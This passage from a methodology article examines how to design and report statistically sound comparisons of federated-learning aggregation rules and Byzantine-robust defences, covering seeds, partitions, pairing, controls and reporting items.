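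Gwardys and colleagues have not established why the discarded images affected the comparison. Keeping them also raised the average number of training steps per client from 1.8 to 2.8 per round. In both versions UPGrad led by nearly 0.7 points after ten rounds, and the lead was smaller at the end. The original experiment may therefore have stopped before FedAvg could catch up. Running it for about 62 rounds instead of 40 would test this explanation, because clients would then take as many steps as in the corrected version.

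### Why more seeds would not have helped

Different seeds led clients to skip different photographs, but about a fifth of the data went unused under every seed. The gain measured with seed i can be written as

dᵢ = δ + b + eᵢ

where δ is the average gain with all the data, b is the effect of the data handling on the gain, and eᵢ is the random variation from that seed. As with the faulty backdoor metric discussed earlier, averaging over more seeds reduces the influence of eᵢ but leaves b unchanged.

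For Pet, δ is about 0.07 points and b is about 0.46. The published interval implies that the paired differences have a standard deviation of about 0.33 points. With 100 seeds and the same spread, the 95% interval would narrow to about 0.45 to 0.59, but the gain would still depend on discarding a fifth of the data.

Although both methods skipped the same images, pairing the runs does not remove the problem, because the skipping affected the two methods unequally. Keeping all the data raised FedAvg's accuracy by 6.13 points and UPGrad's by about 5.67, a difference of 0.46 points.

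*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that repeated readings of one laboratory sample measure repeatability, not the variation between separately prepared samples. Seeds within one protocol are like repeated readings of one sample, even though each involves a complete training run.

The Pet runs also all began with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large image collection. Knopov and Shvai note that a comparison that reuses one pretrained model supports a narrower conclusion than one that repeats the pretraining.

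A similar fault in time-series forecasting affected test data instead of training data. Averaging the error over batches without weighting them by size gives a small last batch too much influence. According to *XCTFormer* (2026), many older programs avoided this by discarding the last batch, while newer ones more often keep it and weight each batch by size.

Discarding test data can reverse a ranking. *TFB* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares two forecasting models, FEDformer and PatchTST, at different batch sizes. FEDformer had the lower error (0.412 against 0.420) with a batch size of 1, which discards nothing, but PatchTST did (0.348 against 0.374) with a batch size of 512, which discards 497 of the 2,545 test cases.

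*How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026) traces this fault to the code for an earlier model, Informer. In September 2026, the code for five of the audited models still discarded the last test batch by default, as did one program that predated the bug report. The developers of xPatch, one of the five, kept the setting to match published baselines and reported corrected results separately. A shared fault can therefore persist across papers as well as seeds.

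### Seeds added after preliminary runs

Gwardys and colleagues increased their seeds from five to 15 on CIFAR-10 and from three to 10 on Pet after seeing preliminary results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that testing repeatedly until a desired result appears inflates false positives, the effect Motulsky simulated.

To check for this, they analysed the added seeds separately, which avoids any bias from the preliminary runs, and report the same result. If the final ten Pet seeds include the original three, all seven new seeds favoured UPGrad (p = 0.016 in a sign test). On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, at least nine of the ten new seeds favoured UPGrad (p ≤ 0.02).

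Repeating the experiment with new seeds guards against lucky early seeds but not against faulty data handling, because the new Pet runs discarded data in the same way. The gain therefore appeared again with the new seeds, but it disappeared when the clients used all their images.

Experimenters who want to look at early results can fix the number of looks in advance and divide the permitted error rate among them, as *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes. For example, requiring p below 0.01 after five seeds and below 0.04 after fifteen keeps the total false-positive rate at or below 5% if each test is valid. Gwardys and colleagues did not do this, and they claim no exact error rate for the study as a whole.

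### Where the CIFAR-10 gain appears

The CIFAR-10 gain also depended on full participation. With all 20 clients taking part in each round, UPGrad gained 0.92 points over ten seeds. When the server drew 10 of the 20 clients in each round, the gain over the same seeds was 0.04 points, and the two methods were equivalent within the 0.5-point margin (p = 0.017). The 0.92-point gain is therefore no evidence that UPGrad would help in deployments where the server samples a few clients from a large population.

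The gain also depended on the partition. With 20 clients and full participation, the gains over ten seeds were 0.06 points at alpha = 10, 0.25 at alpha = 1, 0.92 at alpha = 0.5 and 0.85 at alpha = 0.1. The gain at alpha = 0.1 was not significant (p = 0.062), although it was almost as large as the gain at alpha = 0.5. Its p-value implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for the paired differences, compared with about 0.5 points in the main experiment at alpha = 0.5.

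More conflict between updates did not reliably mean more benefit from UPGrad. When each of five clients held two classes that no other client had, 99% of pairs of updates conflicted in the average round, but UPGrad produced no detectable gain. It did produce a detectable gain at alpha = 0.5, where 57% of pairs conflicted. The number of clients also differed between these two experiments, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of conflict.

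### Two controls

Even a repeatable gain does not show that UPGrad works by avoiding conflict, because UPGrad also shifts weight towards clients with less data. On CIFAR-10, the half of the clients with less data had 34% of the total weight under FedAvg and 47% under UPGrad. *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025) notes that weighting hospitals by their amount of data can leave smaller ones under-represented, so this shift might be useful on its own.

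To test this explanation, Gwardys and colleagues ran a first control that gave all clients equal weights and ignored conflict. In a second control, they rotated the mean by the angle UPGrad would have used, but in a random direction, to test whether any change of that size would help. The table gives gains over FedAvg with ten seeds and full participation. The Pet results use the original data handling.

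| Method | CIFAR-10 gain | Seeds with a gain | Pet gain | Seeds with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPGrad | +0.92 | 10 | +0.52 | 10 |
| Equal client weights | +0.96 | 9 | +1.37 | 10 |
| Random rotation | +0.17 | 6 | −0.01 | 4 |

On CIFAR-10, equal weights and UPGrad were equivalent within 0.5 points (p = 0.009). On Pet, equal weights scored 0.84 points higher than UPGrad (p = 0.001). Avoiding conflict is therefore unnecessary for a gain of this size, although UPGrad could still reach the same accuracy through a different mechanism. Nobody has tested whether equal weights keep their advantage on Pet when clients use all their images.

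The random rotation is a less exact control on CIFAR-10. It turned the mean by 9.9° on average, while UPGrad turned it by 16.2°. The angles differ because UPGrad's angle depends on the model, and the two methods led to different models. A larger random rotation might have had a different effect.

Comparisons of defences may also need the equal-weights control. Krum and the coordinate-wise median ignore how much data each client has, whereas FedAvg gives more weight to clients with more data. When clients hold different amounts of data, replacing FedAvg with either defence changes both the influence of small clients and the protection against malicious ones. An equally weighted mean would help to separate the two effects.

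### What Gwardys and colleagues recommend reporting

For rules that aim to reduce conflict, they recommend six measurements besides accuracy:

1. The amount of conflict relative to the maximum possible. The average cosine between K updates cannot be below −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five clients but only −0.05 for 20.
2. How often the plain mean conflicts with a client's update, measured in both methods' runs. On CIFAR-10 at alpha = 0.5, this happened in 83% of rounds in UPGrad's runs and 7% in FedAvg's.
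3. How closely the updates match the clients' true gradients. In the same experiment, the median cosine between them fell from 0.85 in the first round to 0.28 in the last.
4. The actual change in each client's loss. UPGrad's step raised at least one client's loss in 8 of 12 rounds checked, despite its guarantee for small steps along true gradients.
5. How much the rule changes the length of the step, and how much it changes the direction once the lengths are equal.
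6. The results of a reweighting control and a random rotation.

The first five take little compute compared with training, while the controls require two more runs per seed. Gwardys and colleagues add that the data pipeline deserves as much scrutiny as the aggregation rule.

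## How to design and report a comparison on a fixed budget

All ten seeds in the Pet experiment used the same data handling, so they supported a narrower conclusion than most readers would want. Experimenters can avoid this by first writing down the conclusion they intend to draw and then repeating whatever it generalises over, which statisticians call the unit of replication.

| Intended conclusion | What to repeat |
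|---|---|
| The defence can fail in this setting | Nothing, after one confirmed run |
| A beats B on this partition | Seeds |
| A beats B on this dataset | Partitions, each with a new set of malicious clients |
| A beats B in general | Datasets and attacks |

To confirm that a defence has failed, the experimenter checks that the same code trains normally without an attack and that the defence was run with a setting at which it ought to work. In the aircraft-engine study, for example, the trimmed mean collapsed because its setting was unsuitable.

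Attacks need different treatment from datasets because an attacker can pick whichever attack works best. Experimenters should therefore report results for each attack, not only the average.

### Dividing 30 runs

Suppose an experimenter compares two defences on D datasets, with P partitions of each dataset and S seeds on each partition. The true difference between the defences varies from dataset to dataset with standard deviation σ_D, between partitions of one dataset with σ_P, and between seeds on one partition with σ_S. If these variations are independent, the variance of the mean difference is

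σ_D²/D + σ_P²/(DP) + σ_S²/(DPS)

For example, the standard deviation might be 3 points across datasets, 2 across partitions and 1 across seeds, with a budget of 30 runs per defence. Using 30 seeds on one partition of one dataset gives a variance of 9 + 4 + 1/30 = 13.03 and a standard error of 3.6 points. Using five datasets, three partitions of each and two seeds per partition gives a variance of 9/5 + 4/15 + 1/30 = 2.1 and a standard error of 1.4 points.

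For a conclusion about one dataset, the first term drops out and D is 1. For a conclusion about one partition, only σ_S²/S remains. The table gives the standard error in points for each kind of conclusion.

| Datasets × partitions × seeds | One partition | One dataset | Datasets in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 30 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 1 × 30 × 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 5 × 3 × 2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
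| 5 × 6 × 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 × 3 × 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

No design is best for all three conclusions. The first design is excellent for conclusions about one partition, but an experimenter who used its 30 results to draw a general conclusion would calculate a standard error of about 0.2 points when the correct value is 3.6.

With the total fixed at 30 runs, the last term of the formula is 1/30 in every design. For conclusions about a dataset or about datasets in general, a new partition is therefore always at least as useful as another seed on an old one, and drawing it takes almost no computation. A second seed on each partition is still useful for estimating how much of the scatter comes from the partition.

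Adding a dataset takes extra runs because each dataset needs its own tuning. Suppose tuning takes 20 runs per defence on every dataset. With one seed per partition, the standard error for a given total number of runs is lowest at about √(20·(σ_P² + σ_S²)/σ_D²) = √(20·5/9) ≈ 3 partitions per dataset. A total of 100 runs per defence would cover tuning and five partitions on each of four datasets, giving a standard error of 1.6 points. Using all 100 runs on one dataset would allow 80 partitions after tuning but leave the standard error at 3.0 points.

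Even a good design may not support a general conclusion. In the design with five datasets, three partitions and two seeds, the experimenter averages the six differences on each dataset and calculates a t-interval from the five averages. This interval would extend about 4 points to either side of the mean. Detecting a true mean difference of 2 points across datasets in general, with 80% power, would take about 23 datasets.

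The formula also treats datasets as a random sample, although researchers choose them deliberately. Knopov and Shvai distinguish how much a result depends on the particular test images from how much it depends on the choice of benchmark. Resampling the test images can measure the first, but the second requires several benchmarks or an explicit model of how benchmarks arise.

A conclusion limited to the datasets tested avoids the assumption. Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine learning papers typically use three to five datasets, too few for tests that treat each dataset as one observation. They point to Dror and colleagues' alternative, which accepts a method only if it improves on every dataset after correction for multiple comparisons. A sign test could not pass Holm's correction with 30 runs split over five datasets, but it could with ten runs on each of three datasets if one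 defence won nearly every run.

### Measurements of the sources of variation

The best way to divide a budget depends on how much the results actually vary with each source of variation. Bouthillier and colleagues measured this for ordinary training, without clients or attackers, on five tasks: classifying photographs, outlining the objects in them, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one text follows from another, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, they trained with 200 seeds and kept everything else fixed.

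To vary the data, they drew a new training set from the available examples each time and tested on the examples left out. Resampling the data this way caused more variance than any other source. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the examples. They also repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three search methods. On average, the choice of hyperparameters caused about as much variance as the initial weights, even though every search was thorough.

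These results suggest that experimenters who vary only the initial weights are capturing only one of the smaller sources of variation. But the results don't give values for σ_D or σ_P, because drawing a new training set doesn't change which dataset is used or how it is divided among clients. Mitra and colleagues and Ergisi and colleagues report one standard deviation per setting, so their results don't separate these spreads for defences either.

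Bouthillier and colleagues also turned their 75% threshold into a test. The experimenter calculates the share of paired runs in which A beats B, then resamples the pairs with replacement many times to get a 95% interval for that share. A counts as better if the lower end of the interval is above 50% and the upper end is above 75%. The test needs 29 runs per method to keep the false positive and false negative rates at 5% when the true share is 75%.

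The test is unreliable with very few runs. If A wins three pairs out of three, every resample contains only wins, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% and A passes. The sign test gives p = 0.25 for the same data. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend their interval only when the share of wins is below 95%, which excludes this case, but in small experiments one method often wins every pair.

The test also ignores the size of each win, which is a problem when comparing defences. In the earlier example, defence A collapses in a fifth of its runs and beats B in the rest. With 29 runs, A would usually pass the test, although B is better on average and never collapses.

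### What later work confirms and disputes

Later studies agree that repeating runs while varying one source of variation, such as the seed, does not measure the effect of another, but they disagree about which source is largest. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of models that interpret images and text, ran one model with three seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points. It warns against using these standard deviations to compare models, because all three runs used the same test items and the choice of items causes most of the uncertainty.

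*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found the opposite when it retrained a language model with different seeds. The variation between training runs was about twice the 3.4-point sampling error of its 1,000-item test. The results are compatible because the seeds in *VANTAGE-Bench* affected only how a finished model produced its answers. Experiments with defences retrain the model each time, so in this respect they are more like the language-model study.

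*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) gives a stronger reason to question repeated runs. Jordan trained 60,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers for each of four training lengths. After 64 passes over the data, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second, so most of their advantage was specific to the images in the first half. Jordan estimates that the variance in accuracy on unlimited new images would be about a twentieth of the variance on the test set. If so, most of the variation in test accuracy between seeds does not reflect differences in model quality.

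The finding does not hold when training is unstable or when the test data differ from the training data. Short training is also an exception, since the standard deviation after only four passes was 0.56 points and luck with the test images would explain only 0.22. Many tests of defences probably fall under these exceptions, because attacks can destabilise training and some simulations stop after a few rounds. When Krum ends near 4% accuracy under one seed and 71% under another, the models clearly differ in quality.

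Jordan also reviews earlier studies that disagree about whether initial weights or data order matters more, but an experimenter who varies both doesn't need to know which does.

Variation between runs in one setting is a poor guide to variation in another. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (Huang, 2026), 50 runs of the same architecture had a standard deviation of 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.69 on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), which studies models that estimate their own uncertainty, found that single-run errors were largest at particular training-set sizes. For defences, pilot runs are most useful near the share of malicious clients at which accuracy starts to collapse. A pilot without attackers would miss the variation near that point. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), which had no attackers,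 the accuracies from 500 CIFAR-10 seeds formed a single, fairly narrow peak.

### Pairing in practice

In a well-paired experiment, both defences in a pair run under the same conditions, and as many of those conditions as possible vary between pairs. One practical way to do this is to create a file for each seed before training starts. The file contains the initial model, the images each client holds, the identities of the malicious clients, and the clients that take part in each round. Every defence reads the same file, so the random numbers one defence draws cannot change the setup for another. If a defence needs a clean dataset on the server, the experimenter withholds those images from the clients in every run, including FedAvg's. Otherwise the baseline would train on extra data.

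*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* attributes positive correlation between paired results to shared starting conditions, shared random shocks and overlapping learning paths. A file that fixes only the initial weights covers only part of what the runs could share. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing when in doubt, but an appendix to their paper overstates the benefit by giving the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σ_A + σ_B. The correct value is √(σ_A² + σ_B²), as the derivation in *FlowCred* (2026), a study of video generators, confirms. When the two standard deviations are equal, the appendix's figure is 41% too high.

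A paired comparison is still unfair if one defence gets more tuning. Each defence, including the baseline, should get the same number of trial configurations on the same tuning seeds. The experimenter then fixes the chosen settings and compares the defences on new seeds. A server operator rarely knows the attack in advance, so tuning against the attack used in the final test gives a defence an unrealistic advantage, even if its competitors get it too.

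The attacker should adapt its updates to each defence, but the malicious clients and their data can stay the same within a pair. An attacker who knows that the server uses Krum will send different updates from one who expects a trimmed mean, and a single fixed attack favours whichever defence it was not designed to beat. The attacker should also put equal effort into tuning against each defence, because a weak attack can make a new defence look strong.

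### What to report

Conference checklists encourage authors to report seeds, hyperparameters and software environments. As *When +1% Is Not Enough* points out, this does not settle how many runs are enough or how to draw a conclusion from a handful of them. For comparisons of defences, six further items would let readers judge the conclusion for themselves:

1. The result of every run, labelled by seed. A mean and standard deviation can hide two clusters, and readers cannot calculate paired differences from them. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) notes that many recent papers give only an average over seeds.
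2. What each seed controls, in particular whether it changes the partition and the malicious clients. Without this, readers cannot identify the unit of replication.
3. An interval for each difference between defences. Separate intervals for two defences can overlap even when the paired difference is clear. Bouthillier and colleagues also advise highlighting every method that the data cannot distinguish from the best one, which prevents a lead of 0.1 points from looking like a victory.
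4. The worst run and the number of collapses, with a definition of collapse chosen in advance, such as less than half the accuracy reached without an attack. An operator who trains only once needs to know how often training fails.
5. The tests planned before the first run, including the main comparison, the number of runs and the smallest difference that matters. Readers can then distinguish a planned test from the best of many unplanned ones.
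6. Every excluded run and the reason for excluding it. A run that crashes because its numbers overflow may be a failure of the defence, and leaving it out would then make the defence look more reliable than it is.

The report should also state the rule for choosing the final model. Knopov and Shvai treat training, checkpoint selection and evaluation as one run, so changing the checkpoint rule changes what the experiment measures.

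### One sentence for one, five and fifteen runs

*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* shows how the wording of a result should depend on the number of runs. Its defence uses a deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement learning program that raises or lowers the server's trust in each client. The abstract concludes that DQN "achieves the best robustness–accuracy trade-off" among four such controllers, including one that acts at random.

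All the experiments use CIFAR-10. A first run of DQN reached 65.3% accuracy. In the five-seed comparison, DQN averaged 61.5 ± 4.1%, while the other controllers stayed near 16%. DQN also had the highest average attack success rate (ASR), at 41 ± 8%, and policy gradient had the lowest, at 27 ± 27%. The table gives wording that the data would support. The last row assumes that fifteen seeds would produce the same means and standard deviations.

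| Runs | Supported wording |
|---|---|
| 1 | In one run on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients, the model reached 65.3% accuracy with DQN. |
| 5 | Over five seeds on CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 61.5% with DQN (95% interval 56 to 67) and about 16% with the other controllers. DQN's ASR averaged 14 points higher than policy gradient's, but the interval of −19 to 48 leaves the direction open. |
| 15 | Over fifteen seeds on CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 61.5% with DQN (59 to 64) and about 16% with the other controllers. DQN's ASR averaged 14 points higher than policy gradient's (−1 to 30), so DQN is unlikely to have a much lower ASR. |

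Five seeds are more than enough to measure the difference in accuracy, but even fifteen might not be enough to establish the difference in ASR. None of the three versions should use the word "best", because a trade-off has a best point only after someone decides how much accuracy to give up for a given reduction in ASR. Models with 16% accuracy may also have a low ASR simply because they have learned little.

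### Objections to repeated runs

The most common objection to repeating runs is cost, and it is a serious one. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis of coding agents in which detecting a 2-point gain took about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which examines tests of a tool for interpreting language models, skipped repeated seeds for its longest training runs because they were too expensive. In its shorter runs, which used three seeds, only 9 of 34 metrics gave the same winner every time. This suggests that skipping repeated seeds can hide how much the winner depends on the seed.

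Better estimates don't always require more runs. An experimenter with 60 runs could test six defences against ten attacks once each, or three defences against four attacks with five seeds. The second plan covers fewer defences and attacks, but it can show whether the differences between defences exceed the variation between seeds. Experimenters can also save compute with little harm to the estimates. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours for 100 runs when they repeated the hyperparameter search for each run, but 21 hours when they searched once and varied the other sources of randomness.

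Some methods that appear to save training runs do not work. Huang tried to adjust statistically for some of the variation between runs, using each run's validation loss a third of the way through training. With 50 runs per model, this narrowed the confidence intervals in eight of nine comparisons, by at most 9%, but with ten runs it widened all nine. Resampling the test images takes little compute but cannot replace repeated training runs. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai with large variation between runs, nominal 95% intervals based only on resampled test items contained the true difference about 53% of the time. Resampling the runs as well raised this to 84% with two runs per method and to 94 or 95% with five to eight.

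Testing on more datasets is more useful than repeating seeds for estimating an average over datasets, but not for drawing conclusions about a single configuration. A two-stage design can combine the advantages of both by running every configuration once, then repeating the few that decide the conclusion. Suppose a defence collapses in one of 25 configurations and is then run there five more times. Five further collapses would put its failure rate in that configuration above about 55% at 95% confidence, while five normal runs would put it below about 45%. The first run should not count in either calculation, because its result was the reason for choosing the configuration.

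A proven defence generally still needs repeated experiments, because theorems about robust aggregation usually bound the error of the combined update, not the accuracy of the trained model, and the bounds can be too wide to rank two rules. A theorem does hold for every seed that satisfies its assumptions, and this sometimes makes repetition pointless, as when the trimmed mean and the median coincided with four clients.

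The assumptions can also fail during a run. Raj P V and colleagues list bounded adversaries as an assumption of robust aggregation and warn that performance may suffer on very uneven data. When the server samples clients at random, some rounds can contain more malicious clients than Krum's proof allows. The theorem does not cover what happens to the model after such a round, so experimenters have to run the simulation with different client samples to find out.
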